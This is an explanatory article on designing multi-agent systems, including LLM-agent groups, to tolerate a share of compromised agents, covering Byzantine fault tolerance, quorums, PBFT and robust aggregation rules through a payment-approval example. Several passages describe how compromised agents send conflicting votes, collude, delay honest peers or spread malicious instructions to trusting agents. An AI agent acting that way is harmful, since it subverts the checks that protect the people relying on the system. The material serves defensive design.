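# Designing multi-agent systems to work with 30% of agents compromised

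## What it means to assume that 30% of agents are compromised

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages, make decisions and act on them. The agents may be servers that hold copies of a database, robots that share a map, or programs built on large language models (LLMs). Since about 1980, computer scientists have designed such systems to keep working when some of the agents fail or turn hostile, a property called Byzantine fault tolerance. Every such design depends on an assumption about how many agents an attacker controls, and designers often assume about 30%.

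### Ten agents and one payment

Suppose a company has ten agents check its outgoing payments, and an attacker controls three of them. When an invoice for $40,000 arrives, each agent examines it and sends the other nine a vote to pay or refuse. The bank releases the money if enough agents vote to pay.

In the literature, *n* is the number of agents and *f* is the largest number that the designer assumes could be compromised. Here *n* is 10 and *f* is 3, so the adversarial fraction, *f* divided by *n*, is 30%. The designer chooses *f* without knowing which agents the attacker controls or how many. The design's guarantees apply if the attacker controls up to three agents, but not if the attacker controls four or more.

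The other seven agents are honest in a narrow sense that goes back to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). They follow the protocol, meaning the agreed rules for sending messages and counting votes, and they do not lie to one another, but they can still make mistakes, such as misreading an invoice.

An agent with a crash fault stops and sends nothing more, while an agent with a Byzantine fault may do anything, including telling different agents different things. The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around a besieged city trying to agree on a plan while traitors among them send conflicting messages. In the payment case, suppose four honest agents vote to pay, three vote to refuse, and a simple majority decides. If the three remaining agents have crashed before voting,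 all seven honest agents count four votes to three and approve the payment. If the three are Byzantine, they can send "pay" to the four agents who favour paying and "refuse" to the three who do not. The first group then counts seven votes to three for paying, while the second counts six to four against. The honest agents have all counted correctly but reached contradictory decisions about the same invoice.

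A protocol should guarantee safety and liveness even when some agents are compromised. Safety means that honest agents never settle on conflicting or forbidden outcomes, and liveness means that they eventually reach a decision. Either is easy to achieve without the other, since ten agents that never decide anything are safe. Designers usually pursue both with a quorum, the number of matching votes required for a decision to count. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) describes a protocol for replicated servers with a quorum of 2*f* + 1, which is seven when three of ten agents are compromised. The seven honest agents can reach this quorum even if the other three stay silent, but only if all seven agree. If one of them wrongly rejects a valid invoice, only six votes remain and the payment stalls.

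Silence is also ambiguous, because an agent that has not answered may be compromised or merely slow. How long the others should wait depends on the network. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) calls a system synchronous if there is a known upper limit on message delays and on differences in processor speed, and asynchronous if no such limit exists. A system is partially synchronous if limits exist but nobody knows them in advance, or if known limits begin to hold only after some unknown moment.

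An attacker can exploit a wrong assumption about timing. Castro and Liskov warn that an attacker may be able to get honest servers excluded as faulty by delaying them, which is generally easier than breaking into them. If the ten payment agents expelled three that were honest but slow, the compromised share would rise from 30% to 43% without a new break-in. Their protocol avoids this problem because its safety doesn't depend on timing. It needs messages to arrive in reasonable time only for liveness.

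### Three meanings of a correct result

Everything above concerns agreement, but a manager who hears that a payment system gives correct results with 30% of its agents compromised will probably expect more.

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) separates three properties that are often all called "correct". Protocol agreement means the honest agents reach the same verdict on the invoice. Semantic validity means the verdict fits the facts. A verdict to pay is valid if the supplier exists, it delivered the goods, and the company owes it $40,000. Execution safety means carrying out the verdict causes none of the harms the company wanted to prevent. Ten agents can unanimously agree to pay a forged invoice. They can also agree to pay a genuine invoice from the account that holds Friday's wages, which is harmful even though the verdict is valid. Validity guarantees safety only if the agents'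 test for a valid payment covers every harm the company wanted to prevent.

The founders of the field acknowledged this limit. Lamport and colleagues required that a few traitors be unable to make the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not define "bad plan" because it was hard to formalize. They used majority voting instead, reasoning that a few traitors could swing the vote only when loyal opinion was almost evenly split, and that neither choice would then be bad. That reasoning works for a judgment call between attack and retreat, but not for an invoice, where half the honest agents may be wrong. For real computers, they noted that a faulty input device may supply meaningless data and that their algorithm ensures only that all processors use the same data. They recommended several separate devices for important inputs, such as redundant radars. Castro and Liskov acknowledge a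 similar limit in file systems, where a faulty client can write garbage to a shared file and all the honest servers will store the same garbage. They limit the damage with access control, a safeguard outside the voting.

In a replicated database, the gap between agreement and truth is tolerable because an honest server running correct code makes no judgments that could be wrong. Castro and Liskov require their servers to be deterministic, so the same request in the same state always produces the same result. LLM agents that judge invoices are not deterministic in this way, and an honest agent can judge wrongly. He and Yu use the term epistemic fault for a wrong judgment by an agent that authenticates properly, answers on time and follows the voting rules. In their example, several agents review a request to give a software account write access to a live system. All of them follow the protocol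 and a quorum approves, yet the change breaches a boundary that the system was supposed to maintain.

In the ten-agent case, with a quorum of seven, the attacker's three votes need only four more. If a convincing letterhead fools four of the seven honest agents, the forged invoice goes through, even though the attacker controls no more than 30% of the agents and no honest agent broke a rule. He and Yu therefore add two allowances to *f*, one for honest agents that endorse the same bad action and one for honest agents whose support for a good action never arrives. The payment system can tolerate three agents of the first kind and none of the second. The approach is sensible, but it relies on past cases to estimate both allowances, and an attacker has an incentive to produce cases unlike those.

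In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of LLM agents to settle on a single number. The groups often failed, even with no attacker present. An outcome counted as "valid" if all honest agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. Validity here does not imply correctness, because the starting numbers were random and there was no true answer to find. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) also reports failures among prompted LLM agents, at shares of hostile agents that classical theory treats as tolerable. The theory establishes that a suitable algorithm exists, but agents that improvise from a prompt may not be running it.

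### Where 30% comes from

The classical protocols need *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 agents to tolerate *f* compromised ones, so the attacker must hold less than a third of the agents. Pease and colleagues proved this limit for unsigned messages, and Dwork and colleagues showed that it also applies to signed messages in a partially synchronous network. Thirty per cent is a convenient round number just below this limit.

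The 30% figure does not seem to have any other source. Decentralized Thoughts' *The threshold adversary* (2019), a post on a research blog about distributed computing, lists the usual assumptions about how many agents are compromised as all but one, fewer than half, and fewer than a third. General web searches turn up no standard that prescribes 30%, although the standards bodies' own catalogues may contain one. The figure is best read as a convention that places a design slightly inside a proven limit, and it is not evidence that a real attacker would stop at 30% of agents.

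Small groups often cannot tolerate having 30% of their agents compromised, because the largest number of compromised agents, *f*, that a group of *n* agents can tolerate is (*n* − 1)/3, rounded down to a whole number.

| Agents (*n*) | Most compromised agents tolerated (*f*) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | 2 | 28.6% |
| 8 | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
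| 10 | 3 | 30.0% |
| 11 | 3 | 27.3% |
| 12 | 3 | 25.0% |
| 13 | 4 | 30.8% |
| 100 | 33 | 33.0% |

Ten agents is the smallest group that tolerates 30% being compromised. Adding an eleventh or twelfth doesn't increase the number of compromised agents the group can tolerate, so the tolerated share falls below 30%. Castro and Liskov also point out that servers beyond 3*f* + 1 slow the system down with extra messages. Several larger group sizes also fall short of 30%, but every group of 28 or more agents tolerates at least that share.

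Rounding matters for the same reason. Thirty per cent of twelve is 3.6. A designer who rounds down to three stays within the limit, but one who rounds up to four needs a thirteenth agent. Berdoz and colleagues ran one of their tests at exactly this point, with four hostile agents and eight honest ones. That is a full third, one agent more than the classical formula permits. (Their hostile agents had to send the same message to everybody, however, and the classical limit depends on their being free to do otherwise.)

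The margin for error also depends on the size of the group. If a designer expects three compromised agents in a group of ten, a fourth breaks the guarantee. In a group of 100, the guarantee still holds with three more than the expected 30.

### What the percentage leaves open

Two designs can both be described as tolerating 30% compromised agents but be built for very different attackers. *The power of the adversary* (Abraham, 2019) lists five decisions that remain after a designer has fixed the network model and the threshold: what kind of corruption the attacker can inflict, how much computing power it has, whether it can choose targets during the attack, what it can observe, and whether it can move its control from one agent to another.

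The most obvious omission from the 30% figure is whether the compromised agents collude. Three agents that fail separately will often cancel one another out, while three controlled by one attacker vote together. Castro and Liskov assume the harsher case, in which an adversary coordinates the faulty servers and delays messages to do the most damage. They also assume that servers fail independently. Their protocol can withstand any amount of coordination among *f* compromised servers, but independence is the reason to believe that no more than *f* will be compromised. To make independence plausible, they recommend different software, different root passwords and a different administrator for each server.

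That assumption is harder to justify for LLM agents. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having groups of LLM agents certify infrastructure changes, treats independence as unsafe to assume because agents built on one model family may share a weakness and fail identically. If seven of the ten payment agents run on the same model, a single deceptive invoice that works on the model may capture seven votes. A limit on the number of compromised agents cannot represent this kind of common-cause failure. *Broadcast Basics*, a set of lecture slides by Pagourtzis, Panagiotakos and Sakavalas, describes an alternative that can, in which the designer lists the sets of agents that an attacker might corrupt together. For the payment system, the list could contain "all agents on model A", however many there are.

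It also matters who picks the compromised agents, and when. In the static model, the attacker chooses them before the protocol starts, and He and Yu's first quorum theorem uses this assumption. Under adaptive corruption, the attacker watches the system run and then decides which agents to take over. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) treats system design as a game against an adversary that picks whichever subset of agents will make the system least safe. This choice can determine whether an attack succeeds. If one of the ten agents tallies the votes and instructs the bank, an attacker needs to compromise only that one, or 10%.

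Both the set of compromised agents and its size may also change over time. A mobile attacker who holds three agents at a time, and a different three each day, could compromise all ten in four days without ever exceeding 30%. Compromise can also spread from agent to agent. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how one compromised agent can pass malicious instructions to peers that trust it until the whole network is affected. Under that kind of attack, a fixed *f* is accurate only at the start, at best.

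An attacker may adapt its behaviour as well as its choice of targets, for instance by voting honestly on small invoices until a large one arrives. Test results depend heavily on how much adaptation the experimenters allow. In the experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, hostile agents could react to earlier rounds but could not forge identities or suppress messages, and only one hostile strategy was tested. A test result at 30% under those rules is not comparable with a proof that a system tolerates 30% of its agents behaving arbitrarily.

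Finally, assuming that 30% of agents are compromised also means assuming that somebody controls who may join, because an attacker who can register new agents at will can raise the share. The 30% may be a share of the whole population or of each group that does the work. Suppose a company has 100 agents, 30 of them compromised, and draws ten at random for each invoice. The chance that a panel contains four or more compromised agents, which is more than a panel of ten can tolerate, is about 35%. A company that wants the limit to hold on nearly every panel must either draw much larger panels or keep the compromised share of the population well below 30%.

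## Proofs about agreement and the one-third limit

Engineers had generally assumed that a system of three computers could tolerate one faulty computer, according to Microsoft's page on the 1980 paper by Pease and colleagues. The paper showed that it cannot if the faulty computer can send the others conflicting messages. Tolerating *f* faulty computers requires a total of *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1. This limit applies to every possible protocol, so getting around it requires changing the assumptions, not better engineering.

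The limit also depends on the problem, and the literature deals with at least three. In broadcast, one agent sends a value to the rest, and the honest agents must all settle on the same value, which must be the sender's if the sender is honest. In consensus, every agent starts with its own value, and the honest agents must settle on one value, which must be their starting value if they all started with the same one. In a replicated service, every honest server must process a continuing stream of client requests in the same order. A design that tolerates 40% compromised agents for one of these problems may fail at 34% for another.

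### Three generals

Lamport and colleagues explain the limit through a broadcast problem with a commander and two lieutenants. The commander orders each lieutenant to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell each other which order they received. Loyal lieutenants must do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must do what he ordered. One of the three may be a traitor. The messages are unsigned, so a traitor can misreport the order he received.

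Suppose the commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is the traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat. Lieutenant 1 has heard "attack" from the commander and "retreat" from Lieutenant 2. He must attack, because a loyal commander told him to.

Suppose instead that the commander is the traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports his order. Lieutenant 1 has heard the same messages as before, so he must again attack. Lieutenant 2 has heard "retreat" from the commander and "attack" from Lieutenant 1. He would have heard the same if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and Lieutenant 1 were lying, so he must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants do opposite things.

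Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be very suspicious of informal reasoning like this and refer them to the earlier paper for a rigorous version. In that paper, Pease and colleagues construct three complete histories of messages in which no honest agent can tell its own history from one that requires a different decision. Their proof allows any number of rounds of messages, even infinitely many, so exchanging more messages would not help. The proof also covers systems with more than three agents. If *n* is 3*f* or less, the agents can be divided into three groups of at most *f*, and each group plays the part of one general. For example, nine agents with three compromised form three groups of three, and ten agents with four compromised form groups of four, three and three.

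Lamport and colleagues show that the same limit applies even to a looser goal, in which the generals need only attack within ten minutes of one another.

Four generals can reach agreement despite one traitor. The commander sends his order to three lieutenants, each lieutenant reports it to the other two, and each follows the majority of the three values he holds. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still holds two true values out of three. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants report honestly, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result. With more traitors, each lieutenant passes on his value by running the whole procedure again among the remaining generals, which takes *f* + 1 rounds in total for *f* traitors. The number of messages grows very quickly. With ten generals and three traitors, a single order takes 9 + 72 + 504 + 3,024 messages, or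 3,609.

### Overlapping quorums

The limit can also be derived by counting votes. Suppose a decision counts once a quorum of *q* of the *n* agents has voted for it. The *f* compromised agents may stay silent, so the honest agents must be able to form a quorum by themselves, which means *q* can be at most *n* − *f*. Two quorums must also never approve contradictory decisions. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* agents. If they share at least *f* + 1, at least one of the shared agents is honest and will not vote for both decisions.

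The largest allowed quorum, *n* − *f*, gives an overlap of *n* − 2*f*. Requiring this to be at least *f* + 1 gives *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1.

With ten agents and three compromised, the quorum is seven. Any two sets of seven share at least four agents, so at least one of them is honest. With four compromised, the system can wait for at most six votes. Two sets of six may share just two agents, and both may be compromised. The attacker's four votes and two honest votes could then approve the $40,000 payment, while the same four agents and two other honest agents could reject it.

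Castro and Liskov explain why the design cannot rely on answers from more than *n* − *f* agents. The *f* agents that have not answered may be honest but slow, in which case *f* of those that did answer may be compromised. The honest answers must still outnumber those from compromised agents.

The two derivations reach the same one-third limit from different assumptions. The three-generals argument assumes that messages always arrive on time but has no signatures. The quorum argument allows signatures but assumes that nobody can tell a slow agent from a silent one. Adding only signatures, or only a punctual network, therefore does not raise the limit.

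### One decision in Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance

Castro and Liskov's protocol, PBFT, applies the quorum argument to a replicated service. Suppose ten servers each keep a copy of the company's account, which holds $50,000, and two suppliers submit genuine invoices for $40,000 each. The account can cover only one invoice, so the servers must process the two requests in the same order, or some will record a payment to one supplier and some to the other.

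One server acts as leader (the paper's term is "primary"), and a request goes through five steps:

1. The client sends a signed request to the leader.
2. The leader gives the request a sequence number, say 12, and proposes it to the other nine servers. This is the pre-prepare phase.
3. Each of the nine checks the signatures and checks that it has not already accepted a different request as number 12. If all is well, it tells every other server that it accepts. A server regards the request as prepared when it holds the leader's proposal and six matching acceptances, which makes seven servers in all.
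4. Each server for which the request is prepared sends a commit message to all the others. A server that holds seven matching commit messages, including its own, executes the request once it has executed numbers 1 to 11.
5. The servers send their results to the client, which accepts a result when four of them have returned it. At most three are compromised, so at least one of the four is honest.

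A compromised leader might propose one supplier's request as number 12 to four honest servers and the other supplier's to the remaining three. Counting the leader and its two accomplices, seven servers can support the first request but only six can support the second. The two requests can't both get seven, because an honest server would have to accept two different requests under the same number. The three honest servers that received the second request fall behind and must catch up later.

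The prepare phase is enough to prevent a conflict under one leader, and the commit phase protects the decision if the leader changes. When an honest server executes a request, it holds seven commit messages. At least four of them come from honest servers that had prepared the request, and the next leader will need those four.

Each server starts a timer when it receives a valid request that it has not yet executed. A client that gets no answer sends its request to every server, so a leader cannot hide it. If the timer runs out, the server stops taking part under the current leader and sends the others a signed message asking for a new leader, along with proof of every recent request that it has prepared. The next server in a fixed rotation becomes leader once it has seven such messages, counting its own. It must then propose again, under the same numbers, the requests that the messages show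 to be prepared. The other servers repeat its calculation and reject the new leader if the result differs.

This process cannot lose an executed request. At least four honest servers prepared the request, and the new leader has heard from seven of the ten servers. Because four plus seven is more than ten, at least one honest server belongs to both groups and supplies the proof.

Three compromised servers cannot force a change of leader by complaining, because a change requires complaints from at least four. They can cause delay when it is their turn to lead. Since the leadership rotates, at most three compromised leaders can serve in a row, and each failed change doubles the time the servers wait before trying again. Progress resumes under an honest leader, provided that network delays don't keep growing faster than this waiting time.

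If all ten servers follow the protocol and every message goes to a single recipient, a request takes 191 messages: one from the client, nine proposals, 81 acceptances, 90 commit messages and ten replies. With 100 servers, it takes 19,901. Some growth of this kind is unavoidable. Dolev and Reischuk studied the minimum number of messages for deterministic protocols in *Bounds on Information Exchange for Byzantine Agreement*. In the worst case, this minimum grows with *n* + *f*². When *f* is a fixed share of *n*, doubling the group roughly quadruples the minimum.

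Messages between servers take little time, though. Castro and Liskov found that a file system built on their protocol ran only 3% slower than a standard file system with no replicas. The version they measured could not yet replace leaders, so the figure applies to normal operation and doesn't show how the system would perform under attack.

### Assumptions that move the limit

Signatures let the lieutenants in the three-generals problem prove that a commander is a traitor if he sends conflicting orders. If he signs both "attack" and "retreat", they have the proof as soon as they compare orders. They can then both fall back on a default agreed beforehand, such as retreat.

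Dolev and Strong (1982), in *Polynomial Algorithms for Multiple Processor Agreement*, turned this idea into an efficient broadcast protocol for synchronous networks. In round *k*, an agent accepts a value only if *k* different agents have signed it, then adds its own signature and passes the value on. The protocol ends after *f* + 1 rounds. A value accepted in the last round has *f* + 1 signatures, so at least one signer is honest and has already sent the value to everyone. This prevents a dishonest sender from revealing a second value to a single honest agent too late for that agent to warn the others. All honest agents therefore finish with the same evidence. If they hold one value, they adopt it, and if they hold more than one, they adopt the default. Two values are enough to expose the sender, so no agent has to pass on more than two, and the number of messages grows only with *n*².

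As Decentralized Thoughts (2019) states the theorem, this works for any number of compromised agents below *n*. If eight of ten agents are compromised, the two honest ones still agree about what the sender said. But Dolev and Strong proved that, to tolerate *f* faulty agents, no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer than *f* + 1 rounds, even with signatures and even if faulty agents only fail to pass messages on. Three compromised agents thus require four rounds in the worst case. Dolev and Strong later reduced the number of messages to the order of *nf* without adding rounds.

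The 80% tolerance applies only to broadcast. For consensus in the same network, with the same signatures, the attacker must control fewer than half of the agents. Suppose that five of the ten payment agents start with "pay" and five with "refuse". If the first five are honest and the other five are compromised but behave honestly, the first five must decide "pay". If instead the first five are the compromised ones, the other five must decide "refuse". If all ten are honest, each half receives the same messages as when the other half is compromised, so the first five pay and the other five refuse, which violates agreement. Signatures do not help, because each agent signs only its own statements. Ten agents can therefore tolerate at most four compromised ones. *Synchronous Byzantine Agreement with Expected O(1) Rounds* describes protocols that achieve the optimum, tolerating *f* compromised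 agents among 2*f* + 1.

All of these gains require messages to arrive on time. Dwork and colleagues proved that signatures do not raise the limit in a partially synchronous network, using an argument similar to the three-generals one. Suppose a system has ten agents, four of them compromised. The six honest agents form a left group of three, who start with "pay", and a right group of three, who start with "refuse". The compromised agents form a middle group, and the network delays every message between left and right. The middle group behaves towards the left group as though it also favoured paying and the right group had crashed. Since a system that tolerates four failures must be able to decide without the three agents on the right, the left group eventually pays. The middle group behaves towards the right group as though it favoured refusing and the left group had crashed, so the right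 group refuses. The middle group's signed messages prove that it contradicted itself, but the honest agents can compare them only after they have acted.

Dwork and colleagues cite earlier proofs that, if no limit on delays ever holds, no deterministic protocol can guarantee consensus even when only one agent may crash.

Trusted hardware can prevent a compromised agent from sending conflicting messages to different agents undetected. Each agent gets a small tamper-resistant component that signs its outgoing messages and numbers them in sequence, and the component never signs two different messages with the same number. A compromised agent can still lie or fall silent, but if it tries to give two groups different versions of message 57, a gap in the sequence or a missing signature will reveal it. Two quorums now need to share only one agent, honest or compromised, because even a compromised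 agent cannot vote both ways. The condition becomes 2*q* − *n* ≥ 1, and with *q* = *n* − *f* this gives *n* ≥ 2*f* + 1. Ten agents with a quorum of six can then tolerate four compromised ones in a partially synchronous network. However, the system now depends on the component, and an attacker who finds a flaw in it can probably exploit the same flaw in all ten agents.

Dividing the work can also reduce the number of servers that process requests. Yin, Martin and colleagues (2003), in *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services*, proposed one group of servers to put requests in order and another to carry them out. The ordering group still needs 3*f* + 1 members. The executing group needs only 2*f* + 1, because its members receive the same requests in a settled order, so honest members compute the same result. The recipient accepts a result once *f* + 1 executors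 have returned it. To tolerate three compromised servers in each group, the company would need ten to put the payments in order but only seven to process them. This is useful if processing takes most of the resources. Four compromised servers in the ordering group could still break the service, so its overall tolerance doesn't rise to three in seven. Like PBFT, the design requires deterministic servers.

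The bounds so far assume that every agent can send messages directly to every other. Lamport and colleagues extended their unsigned protocol to networks with fewer links, but each agent then needs 3*f* suitably connected neighbours. In a group of ten agents, three of them compromised, each agent would still need a direct link to all nine others. If messages are signed and the network is synchronous, the honest agents only need to form a connected network among themselves, although messages relayed through several agents take more rounds.

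| Problem | Conditions | Agents needed | Most compromised among ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Synchronous, no signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Broadcast | Synchronous, signatures | *f* + 2 | 8 |
| Consensus | Synchronous, signatures | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |
| Consensus | Partially synchronous, with or without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Replicated service | Partially synchronous, signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 3 |
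| Replicated service | Partially synchronous, trusted hardware | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |
| Execution only | Order of requests already settled | 2*f* + 1 | 4 |

(Broadcast with signatures needs *f* + 2 agents only because the problem is trivial with fewer than two honest ones.)

The partially synchronous rows apply to agents that communicate over the internet. A company that set a deadline and treated the network as synchronous would be vulnerable to attackers who delay messages, as Castro and Liskov warn.

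### Choosing between a wrong decision and none

The formula *n* ≥ 3*f* + 1 uses the same *f* for safety and liveness, but a designer can set different limits for the two by changing the quorum size *q*. Any two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n* agents, and contradictory decisions are impossible if at least one of those agents is honest, so safety holds with up to 2*q* − *n* − 1 compromised agents. Liveness holds with up to *n* − *q*, because the honest agents can still fill a quorum.

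For ten agents, the choices look like this:

| Quorum (*q*) | Smallest overlap of two quorums | Compromised agents that safety survives | Compromised agents that liveness survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Each extra vote in the quorum raises the number of compromised agents allowed for safety by two and lowers the number allowed for liveness by one. If four of ten agents are compromised, a quorum of seven allows two contradictory decisions to pass, each with the attacker's four votes and three honest ones. A quorum of eight prevents this, though the system may stop. "Tolerates 30%" is therefore an incomplete description of a ten-agent system. With a quorum of eight, the system stays consistent with up to 50% of its agents compromised, but it is sure to keep working only with up to 20% compromised.

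A larger quorum requires changes elsewhere in the protocol. In PBFT, a client accepts a result when four servers return it, on the assumption that at most three are compromised. For safety to hold with seven compromised servers, the client must wait for eight matching replies, because otherwise the attacker could invent a result.

For the company's payments, stopping is usually better than risking contradictory decisions. A late payment means some interest and an apology, while two contradictory decisions could send $80,000 out of an account that holds $50,000, and the bank may be unable to get the money back. Dwork and colleagues point out in their proofs that a violation of safety happens at a definite moment and no later improvement in the network can undo it, whereas a system that has only failed to decide may still do so when messages start arriving again.

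With a quorum of nine, an attacker who controls two agents can halt every payment by keeping them silent, which may be all an extortionist wants. Honest agents that crash or sincerely disagree also reduce the number of votes for a payment, so the attacker then needs fewer silent agents to block it. The company will need another way to pay urgent bills, and that method must be at least as hard to abuse as the voting. Otherwise an attacker will block the vote to push a forged invoice through the emergency procedure.

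Some systems, such as a group of drones in the air, cannot stop when their agents fail to agree. The designer could have each drone switch to a default action, such as landing, when a timer runs out. In a partially synchronous network, however, this again risks contradictory decisions, because some drones may receive the last vote just before their timers expire and others just after. A default action is safe only if it does no harm when some agents take it and others follow the agreed plan.

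### What the agents may agree on

The definition of consensus allows a wrong decision and sometimes requires one. If a forged invoice fools all seven honest agents, they all start with "pay", and a protocol that refused the payment would violate the definition.

The definition of agreement used by Dwork and colleagues allows any outcome when the honest agents start with different values, even one that most of them oppose. Suppose that six of seven honest agents want to refuse an invoice, but the seventh is deceived by the letterhead and wants to pay. In the paper's protocol for signed messages, an agent treats a value as permissible once *f* + 1 others vouch for it. The deceived agent and the three compromised ones make up the four needed. If a compromised agent then leads and proposes "pay", all seven honest agents can end up agreeing to the payment, although six judged it wrong, because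 they check only whether the value is permissible.

To prevent this outcome, the designer can use the method of Pease and colleagues, in which the agents agree on a full list of everyone's values, with each honest agent's value recorded correctly, and then all apply the same rule to the list. In this case the list would contain six votes to refuse and at most four to pay, so a majority rule would refuse. The quality of the result then depends on the honest majority's judgment and the rule that combines the votes.

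PBFT leaves even more to the application. Its servers check that a request is properly signed and that the client has the right to make it, but they don't vote on whether it is a good idea. Castro and Liskov discuss a simple case of this problem, the time stamp on a file. Each server's clock reads slightly differently, so the leader can propose a time, but a compromised leader might send everyone the same wrong one. The servers must therefore be able to check the proposed value against data they already share. This is feasible for a time stamp, which should at least be later than the previous one. Checking whether a supplier delivered the goods is much harder, because the answer isn't in the servers' data.

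For values that the leader cannot be trusted to choose, Castro and Liskov suggest collecting proposals from 2*f* + 1 servers and taking, for example, the median. With seven proposals and at most three compromised servers, the median cannot lie outside the range of the honest proposals. Agreement alone does not constrain the value in this way. The value can still be wrong if the honest servers are wrong. For example, if their clocks are all an hour slow, the agreed time will be too.

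## Proofs about combining answers from partly dishonest agents

A consensus protocol succeeds if all honest agents end up with the same value, even a poor one. A rule for combining answers must also produce a result close to what the honest agents reported. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) describes this difference for computers that train a model together, each proposing changes to it. The computers could use a consensus protocol to settle on one change, but they could not check that it came from real data, so a compromised computer might have proposed it.

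An aggregation rule turns many answers into one. Most proofs about these rules assume a trusted collector that receives one answer from each agent. Compromised agents then cannot tell different agents different things, and many rules work as long as fewer than half of the agents are compromised. Without a trusted collector, the agents must first agree on the list of answers, and the limits on agreement apply to that step. The one-third limit also applies if the collector cannot wait for slow agents, because the missing answers may be honest ones.

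### Large lies and small ones

Suppose ten agents estimate the value of a delivery. The seven honest agents report $97, $98, $99, $100, $101, $102 and $103, and the three compromised agents each report $1,000. The mean is $370. The median is $101.50, halfway between the fifth and sixth estimates in order of size.

A single compromised agent can move the mean to any value. If the other nine estimates average $100, it can raise the mean to $500 by reporting $4,100. Blanchard and colleagues prove that the same is true of any weighted sum that gives every agent's answer a nonzero weight.

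The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push its result arbitrarily far. With ten estimates, it is one in ten for the mean and one half for the median. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth estimates in sorted order. If four agents are compromised, both of these still lie within the range of the honest estimates, but if five are, the attacker can make one of them arbitrarily large or small.

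Now suppose the three compromised agents report $103 instead of $1,000. An honest agent gave the same figure, so no rule based only on the numbers can identify the false reports. The median is still $101.50, while the mean is $100.90, which is closer to the honest average of $100. The median protects against large lies but is slightly less accurate than the mean in this example, where the lies are small.

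Small lies can move the median further when the honest agents disagree more. If seven honest estimates ran from $70 to $130 in steps of $10, three false reports of $130 would raise the median from $100 to $115.

Some error of this kind is unavoidable. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) takes the squared distance between a rule's result and the honest average, and divides it by the variance of the honest answers. The largest value this ratio can reach is the rule's robustness coefficient. The paper proves that no rule has a finite coefficient unless *n* is greater than 2*f*, and that no coefficient can be lower than *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

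A small example shows why. Seven agents report $100 and three report $110. If the three are compromised, the honest agents agree perfectly, so a rule with a finite coefficient must return exactly $100. If the compromised agents are instead three of those who reported $100, the rule receives the same ten numbers and still returns $100, but the honest average is $104.29. The honest answers now have a standard deviation of $4.95, so the $4.29 error is 0.87 standard deviations.

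With one, two, three and four compromised agents among ten, this minimum worst-case error is 0.35, 0.58, 0.87 and 1.41 standard deviations, respectively. At 49% compromised, it is nearly five. The minimum depends only on the fraction of agents compromised, so a larger group with the same fraction does no better. A designer can reduce the error in dollars by making the honest agents more consistent, such as by giving them better data, but consistent agents can all be wrong in the same direction.

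### Four robust rules

The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the highest answers and the same number of the lowest, then averages the rest. Dropping three from each end gives $101.50 in both versions of the example. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) points out that this rule requires the designer to know how many agents are compromised. If the designer drops only two from each end, one report of $1,000 remains and the result is $250.83.

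Many answers consist of several numbers, and taking the median of each number separately may give an inconsistent result. For example, if three agents read a blurred invoice, one might read 10 units at $4, for a total of $40, another 20 units at $3, for $60, and the third 5 units at $10, for $50. The separate medians are 10 units, $4 and a total of $50. No agent read that combination, and 10 units at $4 come to $40, not $50.

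The geometric median treats each answer as a point in space and returns the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For single numbers, this is the ordinary median. Unlike the mean, which distant answers pull harder, the geometric median gives every answer the same pull regardless of distance, so three distant answers cannot outweigh seven that lie close together. It tolerates any number of compromised agents below half.

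Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that returns one of the submitted answers. Two colluding agents can defeat the simpler rule of choosing the answer with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. In the delivery example, suppose two compromised agents say $1,000 and the third compromised agent says $300. The mean of all ten estimates is then $300, and the mean always has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the rule picks the third agent's answer. Searching every subset of *n* − *f* answers for the most tightly packed one resists collusion, but for 100 agents with 30 compromised there are about 3 × 10²⁵ subsets to check.

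Krum avoids both problems by comparing each answer only with its nearest neighbours. It scores each answer by summing the squared distances to the *n* − *f* − 2 other answers closest to it, and returns the answer with the lowest score. With ten agents and three compromised, each answer has five neighbours. The estimates of $99, $100 and $101 each score 19, while an estimate of $1,000 scores over two million, because at least three of its five neighbours come from honest agents.

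Krum does worse than the median against small lies. If the compromised agents say $103, the estimates of $102 and $103 tie for the lowest score, because the false reports make the top of the honest range look like its centre. Krum then returns one of those two estimates.

| Rule | Most compromised agents tolerated among ten | Result if three say $1,000 | Result if three say $103 |
|---|---|---|---|
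| Mean | 0 | $370 | $100.90 |
| Median or geometric median | 4 | $101.50 | $101.50 |
| Trimmed mean, three from each end | 3 | $101.50 | $101.50 |
| Krum, set for three | 3 | $99, $100 or $101 | $102 or $103 |

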